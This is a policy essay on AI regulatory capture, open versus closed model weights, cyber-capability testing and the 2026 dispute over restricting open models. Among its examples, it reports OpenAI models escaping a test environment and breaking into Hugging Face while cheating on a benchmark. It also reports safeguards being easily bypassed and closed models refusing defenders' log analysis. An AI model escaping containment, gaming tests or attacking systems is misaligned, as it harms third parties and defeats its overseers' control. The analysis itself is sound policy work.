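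Two researchers read each article separately, marked the mechanisms they saw and copied out the supporting passages. Their first labels matched exactly on 21 articles, matched partly on 44 and had nothing in common on 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. For example, one reader had labeled a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defense startup as economic coercion of government. The team decided that coercion required an explicit threat and removed the label. Such discussion corrects mistakes, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team using the same list might have reached quite different totals.

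The articles came from two places. Seventy-five were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, which covered the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from a collection that the researchers had built up by sharing articles among themselves. The project's web page describes all 100 as published around the four events, but the paper describes only the Reuters stories that way. The two groups gave very different results:

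| | Researchers' collection (25 articles) | Reuters sample (75 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms found | 79 | 170 |
| Average per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with people moving between government and industry | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with the argument that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| Articles with complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |

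Lobbying was more than ten times as common in the articles the researchers collected themselves. The Reuters sample has its own bias. The team narrowed thousands of search results by keeping only headlines that contained certain words, including "antitrust" and the names of large companies. This probably helps explain why companies' disregard for existing law, including antitrust law, appeared so often.

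These counts also measure reported tactics, not captured policies. A former minister who joins an AI company counts as an instance in the news study even if no law changes, but that would not be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether the tactics affected regulation. They nevertheless conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency, a political judgment that the counts can't establish.

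The arguments they recorded are more informative. They identified 11 recurring justifications for industry's position, drawn from the 49 articles that contained any. "Regulation stifles innovation" was the most common, appearing in 16% of all the articles, followed by complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest. None of the 11 was that AI is too dangerous for small companies or the public to have. If incumbents were publicly using fear of AI to shut out competitors, we might expect that argument to appear at least occasionally. However, the researchers were recording justifications for what they had already labeled as capture, and they may not have counted a safety warning as one. News articles also miss most of what companies tell officials in private.

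### Who supplies evidence to regulators

When an American agency proposes a rule, it usually has to invite written comments and consider them. A well-funded company could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else has the resources to answer. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked the model's accuracy against comments they had labeled by hand.

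Businesses submitted more of these comments than any other group, but supported them with less evidence. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with information through public comments alone. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' interviews, in which only one person mentioned information overload.

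Counting citations can miss a company's main advantage, though. AI developers often have unpublished information that others lack, such as how they trained a model or how often its safeguards fail. A company could reveal a little of this in a comment without citing anything, or withhold it. This kind of control over information came up in nine of the 17 interviews in the 2024 study. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources at about three times the rate of businesses, so companies may also leave some of the formal argument to them.

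The results mostly leave out ordinary people. The researchers excluded more than 10,000 short comments, about 80% of them written by individuals, because short comments rarely contain much substance. They also couldn't determine whom the regulators listened to, since many of the proposals haven't yet led to a rule. Tran and colleagues review earlier research on other subjects, which found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. It also found that when agencies cite a comment, they leave the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

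Private access to policymakers is much less equal than access through public comments. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues, and accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year. If companies have more influence than others, it is more likely to come from these meetings than from public comments, which anyone can read and answer.

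### Safeguards against capture

Proponents of this view want government to keep regulating but to depend less on the companies it regulates. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding research with non-industry money, requiring more disclosure, and giving outside groups better access to policymaking.

Technical staff would let an agency check a company's claims itself. Companies now help pay for some government jobs, including those of technical advisers, so public funding would remove a possible conflict of interest. Better pay would also make officials less eager to leave for industry. Strict limits on moving between government and industry would also help, but could deprive the government of some of the people who understand the technology best. Academics need computing power and data as well as grants to be independent, because researchers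 who can study large models only with a company's help have a reason not to offend it.

Disclosure is cheaper but probably less effective. Most of the interviewees doubted that transparency alone would do much, and one thought that publishing officials' meetings with lobbyists would help only slightly. Another cited American laws on lobbying and foreign agents as strictly enforced disclosure rules that worked. Access for other groups matters most before a bill exists, because the first draft determines what everyone argues about afterward. But wider consultation takes time, and AI changes quickly.

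Birhane and colleagues draw on campaigns against tobacco companies to propose binding rules for contact between officials and industry. They also want declarations of conflicts of interest, independent audits and more investigative journalism. A government already close to the industry may not adopt such measures voluntarily, so they look to lawsuits, protests and labor organizing to force it to act. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policy for Whom?*, go further, blaming capitalism itself rather than particular lobbyists and calling for democratic control over technological infrastructure.

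Some of these safeguards would be just as useful to people who prefer private governance. *Regulatory Markets* suggests that the government might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies, but concedes that this oversight would require robust public funding. The government would also need its own experts to recognize a bad audit.

None of these measures directly lowers a small developer's cost of complying with a rule. A civil society group with better access might ask for mandatory audits that only large companies can afford. Small developers would benefit if they were also given the new access, or if an agency's own engineers could tell when a cheaper test would work just as well.

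### Weak rules for some and heavy rules for others

The same law can burden small firms more than large ones, so evidence that large companies try to weaken regulation is consistent with the view that regulation protects them. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend more.

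Moving duties from model developers to the businesses that use their models can have a similar effect. A European interviewee described this as a way of weakening regulation, which is true for the developers. But the duties would then fall on the many small companies that build products on a few large developers' models. These companies would often lack the information about the models that they need to comply.

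Removing exemptions to strengthen weak rules can also hurt small developers. Google told the EU that the AI Act should leave out open-source software, and the final law included an exemption. An industry coalition whose members include Meta and IBM asked for similar exceptions throughout SB 1047. Yew and Judge see a risk that companies will define "open source" to suit themselves, as critics say Meta did with its Llama models. If lawmakers responded by abolishing such exemptions, Meta could hire more lawyers, but a three-person company releasing an adapted model might have to stop. A narrower exemption, such as one limited by the developer's revenue, would avoid some of that damage.

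Incumbents' opposition to bills such as SB 1047, which applied only to the largest companies, is evidence that they don't welcome every safety law as a barrier to entry. They might respond differently to a law that also covered small competitors.

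## The view that powerful models should not be open to everyone

Some people think the most powerful AI models are too dangerous for everyone to have, and want to restrict access to them. They argue this most forcefully about open weights. They could be right even if the companies that agree with them also want less competition.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, during that month's dispute over open weights. He wrote that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open models or monitor their use, and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn." He fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. But he denies wanting a ban on open models, and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good." He also thinks it would be pointless to stop American businesses from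 using Chinese open models, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with less capable models exempt. A month earlier, he had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing found unacceptable risks, as Fiegerman (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Be Able to Block New Models*.

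OpenAI's position is vaguer. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* said that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness" but show the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly and manage their risks. OpenAI publishes an open-weight model and hasn't explained how such a framework would treat other open-weight models.

### The argument in steps

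The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI capabilities can cause mass harm.
2. People who download a model can remove its safeguards.
3. Nobody can recall the weights after release.
4. Therefore, the decision about whether to publish a dangerous model has to come before release.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made a similar argument in its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI said that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" because the developer permanently loses control over access and safeguards.

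A developer can publish a closed model later but can't recall the copies of one it has already published, so delay can be worthwhile even if the model is probably safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open release would be worth $100 million a month to its users and has a 1% chance of enabling attacks that cause $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million. Three months of testing would cost users $300 million in lost benefits, so it would be worthwhile if it had a better than 60% chance of catching the danger. But if an equally capable model were already available for download, withholding this one would prevent far less damage, and the delay probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

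The argument depends mainly on the premise about mass harm. A model that can only translate recipes also has removable safeguards and can't be recalled, but nobody objects to its publication. Supporters of open weights largely accept that release is irreversible and count it as an advantage, because no company can then control who uses the model. The disagreement is over how much harm a particular model makes possible, and whether it helps attackers more than defenders. Amodei himself says that testing should settle this, not assumption. The argument also leaves open whether a developer, an outside auditor or a government should decide if a model is released.

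### How well safeguards hold

Strong evidence shows that open models' safeguards are weak. AISI explains that anyone with a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's own tests of recent open models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI set.

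Z.ai added more protection to its next model, GLM-5.3. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques didn't work on Anthropic's safeguarded models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their results agree with what AISI found on other open models.

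Closed models aren't secure either. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, its Astra model failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden hacking requests. OpenAI can respond by limiting and monitoring risky accounts more closely, which open-weight developers can't do. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio on modular training, which might narrow this difference by making open models safer.

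### What the strongest models can do

The best public evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from hacking tests. AISI builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can break into them without human help. One network, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI concluded at the time that the model could exploit poorly protected systems.

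By December, models could break into much better protected networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. That network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

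The test made the task easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier outside evaluation, found that the model posed a meaningful risk to real systems but didn't succeed against fully hardened targets.

OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. Breaking into one company isn't mass harm, but an attack that costs $50 and needs no expert could be repeated against thousands of organizations. AISI's result makes that danger much more credible, though it doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed against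 companies that were watching for them.

In Amodei's most frightening example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. Companies can often repair vulnerable software in days, so evidence about hacking doesn't transfer easily to biology. AISI likewise warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests.

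### How long a restriction can work

Keeping a model closed limits access to a capability only until someone publishes an open model that has it. Researchers estimate this delay by taking an open model's test score and finding how much earlier a closed model first reached it.

AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In October, Barry estimated the lag for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag in general ability of four months for the first part of 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on December 3 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

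| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The estimates use different tests, so the small differences between them may mean little. Together they suggest that restricting a closed model's hacking abilities keeps them from the public for about half a year, until open models match them. This fits the history of Mythos Preview. Anthropic limited access to it in April 2026, and by late September Fasano and colleagues wrote that similarly capable models "have now arrived," some of them open. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) later found that an open model whose weights came out in November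 matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. If the gap stays the same, an open model with Astra's hacking abilities would appear in the first half of 2027.

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments can no longer keep these capabilities from malicious users. This slightly overstates the case, because a six-month lag is useful if people spend it repairing software. But the lag is a serious problem for a purely American restriction, because the leading open model is Chinese. A rule that bound only American publishers would leave that model available and remove weaker competitors. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and hopes that China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, which threaten it too.

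He also wants to slow the followers by tightening controls on chip exports to China and cracking down on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If this worked, the followers would fall further behind and restrictions would last longer. Whatever the motive, it would also weaken some of the American labs' cheapest competitors.

Two details affect how much time a restriction gives defenders. First, the estimates start when a closed model becomes publicly available, but Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Defenders could have longer to prepare if a lab gave them access during that period. Second, most people can't run the largest open models at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards took up to a year to match the frontier. An organized criminal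 group could rent servers to run the larger models instead of waiting.

### Marginal risk

Opponents of restriction reply that a dangerous model may add little to existing danger. Criminals already have hacking software, human experts and older models, and some will find ways to misuse closed models. Opponents therefore argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the extra harm it would cause. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but argues that restricting access won't stop sophisticated attackers and may favor large AI companies.

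Official tests compare the capabilities of open and closed models, but the risk from an open model also depends on whether attackers can already misuse closed ones. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reached a similar conclusion about that Chinese model before its weights were due for release. A weaker open model would add little for an attacker who can already get around a closed model's safeguards, but it would give an attacker who can't, or who fears getting caught, a tool that nobody monitors.

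*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) comes closer to measuring how much risk a model's release adds. It found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser before users had received the relevant security updates, for about $1,000 in computing per attack. This is more informative than a benchmark score because it gives the price of an attack on software that 200 million people use. To calculate the marginal risk, we would also need to know what the same attack would cost using a human expert or a closed model, and how many more people would attempt it at the lower price.

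Records of actual attacks would be even better evidence. On October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, as Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster. But a month is a short time to plan, carry out and investigate a major attack, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

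Supporters of restriction argue that marginal risk grows as models improve. A model that only repeats textbook material adds almost no risk, while one that can carry out an attack by itself replaces an expert the attacker would otherwise need. These abilities are also improving quickly. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded even that trend.

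This answer is convincing when a model is compared with books, search engines and ordinary software, but weaker when the comparison includes other AI models, because they improve too. The first open model to reach a new level of hacking ability may add a lot of risk, but a second one released a week later adds much less. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, blocking a similar American model would achieve little.

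Marginal risk can also be misleading if regulators apply it to one release at a time. Ten releases could each add a little to what was already available and all pass, even though together they moved the public from harmless tools to very dangerous ones. A regulator could avoid this by setting an absolute limit on certain capabilities, but the limit would protect people only if developers in other countries respected it.

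### Giving defenders a head start

A temporary restriction can be useful even if open models will catch up. In staged access, a developer first gives a dangerous model to people who protect important systems, and releases it more widely after they have had time to prepare. This can help because a defender who fixes a flaw removes it for every later attacker, including those with equally good models.

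Anthropic gave this reason for limiting Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a program called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say they used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone writes a fix and users install it. The Firefox experiment shows that installation can be the slow step, and that attackers can exploit the delay. A sensible first stage would therefore last long enough for users to install the fixes, and the developer would judge it by how many systems were repaired.

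A developer can stage access to a model and still release its weights openly. Z.ai announced in August 2026 that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their most capable models for hacking. Two weeks is very little time to repair the world's software, however.

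Z.ai also raised a fair objection to the closed version. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers need advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control those tools, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Much important software depends on volunteers whom a large company may never think to invite. If the first group to get access consists mostly of the model developer's biggest customers, staged access will protect those customers and give them a commercial advantage while smaller organizations remain exposed.

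The principle works much less well in biology. If defending against a new virus takes years, a six-month head start won't be enough, and the model would have to stay restricted for a very long time. That would require the kind of international agreement Amodei hopes for, because the lag alone is too short. In hacking, where six months can make a real difference, the same reasoning supports a restriction with an end date.

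Mandatory tests would need similar care, because even rules that treat open and closed models alike, as Amodei's proposal does, could favor closed ones. A closed developer could pass by showing that it monitors users and blocks dangerous requests, while an open developer would have to show that its model was safe even after someone had removed the safeguards. Above some level of capability, only closed models might pass, and the companies that sell them would gain customers who would otherwise have run an open model themselves.

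## The view that wide access protects against concentrated power

A rule that only closed models can satisfy would leave the strongest tools with a few companies and the governments that supervise them. Some advocates of open weights worry about this more than about prices. Even if five companies competed and sold subscriptions for a dollar a month, nobody outside them could examine the models, change them, or keep using one after its owner refused service.

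### Howard's case against licensing

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made this argument early, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for the most capable models and discussed licensing as a way to enforce them. Many of the people who wrote it had ties to OpenAI or Google.

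Howard begins with the fact that these models are general-purpose tools. Nobody can build a computer that writes letters but can't write a blackmail threat, and he thinks the same is true of AI. A regulator who wants a guarantee of safety therefore has to keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The company's staff can still retrain the full model, study its weights and use it to build a better one, so their lead grows. If AI becomes as powerful as some developers expect, he argues, the groups with full access could become more powerful than any state.

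He also doubts that restrictions would stop dangerous people. They could steal the weights, bribe an employee or train their own model, which he estimated in 2023 would cost about $100 million. A licensing board would attract the same people, because it would decide who could build the technology. A government might have to monitor personal computers to enforce the board's decisions, since volunteers could pool their machines to train a model.

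Howard would regulate uses instead. He would hold people liable for the harm they do with AI, require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure, and secure dangerous equipment such as machines that print DNA. His proposal depends on his claim that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. An incident in July 2026 weakened that claim by showing that testing, which is part of development, can harm a company that has nothing to do with the test. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark.

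His worry about companies' private advantage has held up better. The short lag between open and closed models doesn't account for what a laboratory does internally with its best model, and publishing older weights wouldn't remove that advantage. In a 2026 post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Howard suggested that if people want to slow AI's self-improvement, the leading laboratory could agree not to use its top model for frontier research while everyone else gets access to it. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite.

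The software developer Armin Ronacher made this argument from a European perspective in June 2026. He accepted that some restrictions may be defensible, but objected to companies training on public works and then stopping open-source developers from learning from the results. He said Europeans would be especially dependent on decisions made elsewhere because their capital markets are weaker.

### The July 2026 dispute

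On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on July 27. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that the model beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In the same article, David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, warned against controls "fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture."

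Four days after the release, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some officials were again considering measures that would amount to a ban. In 2025 they had discussed four:

- adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that Americans need a license to supply
- publishing a security advisory to discourage American companies from using Chinese models
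- letting American companies host such models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- using the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains

Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all four, but some of those officials had since left. One unnamed source also said that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. Amodei says Anthropic never advocated a ban, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he had not taken part in any conversation with officials about banning Chinese open models. These statements leave open the possibility that the companies' allies lobbied for a ban, though an anonymous remark isn't enough to establish that they did.

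On July 24, 25 organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). Much of it is about competition and customers' control over their data, but the signers also made the political argument for wide access. They wrote that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect," and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also said defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They conceded that published weights can't be recalled and that modified copies are hard to trace, but opposed prohibition as a response.

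OpenAI and Google weren't among the first signatories but signed over the following weekend. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) puts the number of names at 235 by August 2. Microsoft's later copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has about 270, including Amazon. Anthropic still hadn't signed. Signing was easy for a closed-model company because the letter opposed "premature" restrictions and committed nobody to publishing weights.

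On July 27, Amodei explained Anthropic's absence. He agreed that open weights widen access, help competition in at least some uses and give customers more control, but he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His greatest fear was also about concentrated power. He wrote in Anthropic's statement that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, might build stronger AI than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression. It would not matter whether that government published its weights, because the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret for its army. This fear was his main reason for wanting chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

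Mike Masnick replied on Techdirt (2026) that the distillation crackdown "adds nothing on safety." If tests catch dangerous capabilities, he argued, it doesn't matter how a model acquired them, so the crackdown would only hobble cheaper competitors. He also warned that mandatory testing could become a box-checking exercise that only the largest companies could afford.

Masnick overstates the first point. American tests wouldn't cover a model that the Chinese army kept to itself, but preventing distillation might make that model worse. Amodei's plan to exempt less capable models partly addresses the second, though it wouldn't help a small company that released a very capable one. But Masnick is right that Anthropic would profit from the crackdown whatever its motive. The Next Web noticed another tension. When a government order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models in June, the company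 protested that other models already offered the same capability. The letter's signers could make much the same objection to restricting open weights.

### Distillation as a ground for restriction

Companies routinely distill their own large models by training smaller, cheaper ones on the larger models' answers. In July the administration distinguished this practice from covert copying on an industrial scale, which it called theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The alleged methods included fraudulent accounts and tricks for evading access controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table."

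Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objected that neither this conduct nor the alleged chip smuggling had anything to do with open weights. A company could copy Claude's answers through fake accounts and keep the resulting model closed.

Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could restrict even models that developers built independently. Sanctions apply to a company, so if a laboratory improperly distilled one model and built four others by itself, sanctions could make all five risky for American businesses. Distillation is also hard to prove. The web is full of AI-generated text, so a model may resemble Claude or ChatGPT even if its developer never queried either. Brockman said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's. Several people told Masnick they didn't see how Kimi K3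 could have been distilled from Anthropic's Fable 5, which had been available only briefly. If suspicion were enough for a penalty, a cautious hosting company might drop an independently built model rather than investigate it.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a proposed Senate defense provision that would also cover models substantially derived from listed Chinese ones, including by distillation. If it became law, an American startup that trained its model on a Chinese model's answers could lose the Pentagon as a customer.

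A narrower rule would avoid most of this. The letter's signers asked for targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying, and Amodei said he wanted the same. For example, penalties for opening fraudulent accounts wouldn't affect developers who hadn't opened any.

A closed-model company can also slow the supply of open models without a new law, by protecting its own service. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the reasoning that copiers could extract from its models by 90 to 99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It acknowledged that legitimate users might face some disruption. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that such safeguards had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model.

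### What the government has decided

In August the administration adopted a voluntary framework that lets companies submit closed models for government review before release. It didn't ban open weights, and the framework explicitly says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution concluded that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. So the argument about concentrated power helped prevent a restriction here. Tech Policy Press published the opposite complaint, that any good reason for the government to supervise closed models' safety controls also applies to open ones.

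The administration also declined to add DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. An interagency panel had approved the listings, but the administration wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Listing might affect users less than either side assumes, since people could download GLM-5.3's weights even though Z.ai was already on the list when it published them.

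In November the Trump administration considered making American companies disclose publicly that they use Chinese AI models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) called this a "name and shame" approach and said officials had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies.

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Entity List penalties for distillation | Threatened in July, not imposed |
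| Liability for American hosts of Chinese models | Considered in 2025, then dropped |
| Government review before release | Voluntary, for closed models |
| Licenses for Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced US computing abroad | In force since November 19 |
| Disclosure of Chinese AI use | Under discussion |

The licensing rule for overseas computing could reduce access the most, though it doesn't mention open weights. Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Americans would keep every model they had already downloaded but wait longer for better ones. The main motive for the rule is fear of China rather than public fear of AI.

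### What researchers and defenders would lose

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that he was "very worried" about researchers losing access to all the Chinese models, because they can't study closed ones as freely.

Researchers would still have American open models. By Raschka's December estimates, the best of these was about 12 weeks behind the best Chinese one, so a complete and effective ban at that point would have set them back roughly 12 weeks in general ability. They could continue work that needs a model's internals but not the latest capabilities. The larger loss would be independent study of the Chinese models, which businesses and governments elsewhere would keep using.

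Open weights don't let anyone inspect a closed model, however. A university that downloads Kimi can look for hidden flaws in it but learns little about the model a police force rents from OpenAI. Checking the police force's model requires a right to audit it, so people who worry about unaccountable power need some regulation as well as open weights.

The break-in at Hugging Face, carried out by a closed-model company's software, is better evidence for the argument about self-defense. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack logs, commercial closed models refused to help because of their security safeguards, so it used open models on its own machines, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). A closed-model company could reduce this problem by approving trusted defenders in advance, but an organization usually doesn't know before an attack that it will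 need approval.

### A safe harbor in exchange for open weights

In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute proposed a bargain that would increase the supply of American open models. The leading laboratories want an antitrust safe harbor so that they can work together against theft and distillation. Under the proposal, any laboratory that claimed this safe harbor would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each version passed an independent risk evaluation.

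The schedule matters because American releases have been occasional and voluntary. A startup can't plan a product around a model that might never come out, so it chooses Qwen or DeepSeek. The leading laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. The protection would let them work together to protect their most advanced models while outsiders got a steady supply of models to run and modify.

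This trade is clever because it asks powerful companies for something in return for a favor. But a laboratory that valued secrecy more than cooperation could decline it. The benefit also depends heavily on which models count as "capable." If a two-year-old model qualified, laboratories would get a valuable legal protection while giving up very little. If only recent models qualified, they might fail the risk evaluation once testers had removed their safeguards, and releases would stop where concentrated power is most worrying.

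The antitrust protection is risky because rivals who meet to discuss stolen models could also discuss prices or when to release new models. Although the proposal is called a safe harbor for open weights, the protection covers cooperation among laboratories. A three-person company that publishes a model would gain better models to build on, but no protection from lawsuits over its own model.

### Who profits and who can run the models

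Large companies are on both sides of this dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, while Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, open or closed. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American startup that released its first open-weight model in October. Many other signers of the letter rent out servers or build products on other companies' models.

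Their interest doesn't refute the argument, just as Anthropic's doesn't refute the case for testing, but it does suggest that open weights might move power instead of spreading it. If hospitals could all run their own models, but only on Nvidia's chips, they would be free of OpenAI and still dependent on Nvidia.

Hardware also limits who can use the strongest open models directly. Z.ai built its latest model, GLM-5.4, on a model with 750 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model that size takes up 750 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips could run it comfortably. At the late-November rental price of $7.19 per chip per hour, that server would cost about $58 an hour, or $41,000 for a month of continuous use. A newspaper or a university could afford this for an important project. Most individuals couldn't,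 although they could buy small amounts of use from a hosting company.

Power may be sufficiently checked if thousands of independent institutions can run a model, even if most people can't. But relying on hosts gives users a new vulnerability, because a government can pressure the hosts. The liability order that officials considered in 2025 would have done this by making it legally risky for American companies to serve the weights, even though the weights would have stayed on the internet.

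The supply of new models is concentrated too. The best open models come from a few Chinese companies, and Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering restricting their export. An argument against depending on a few American companies is weaker if the alternative depends on the Chinese government's permission.

### Attackers get access too

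Howard responds to concerns about misuse by arguing that most people aren't malicious and will use powerful AI to create and protect. But a well-meaning majority doesn't guarantee safety if one attacker can do more damage than thousands of defenders can prevent. As the previous section discussed, biological attacks are harder to defend against than hacking, because a vaccine can't protect everyone quickly the way a software fix can.

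In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report describing break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case shows that wide access can do harm, but not how much the open weights contributed, because DeepSeek also sells access through its own servers and a skilled attacker might have succeeded with older tools.

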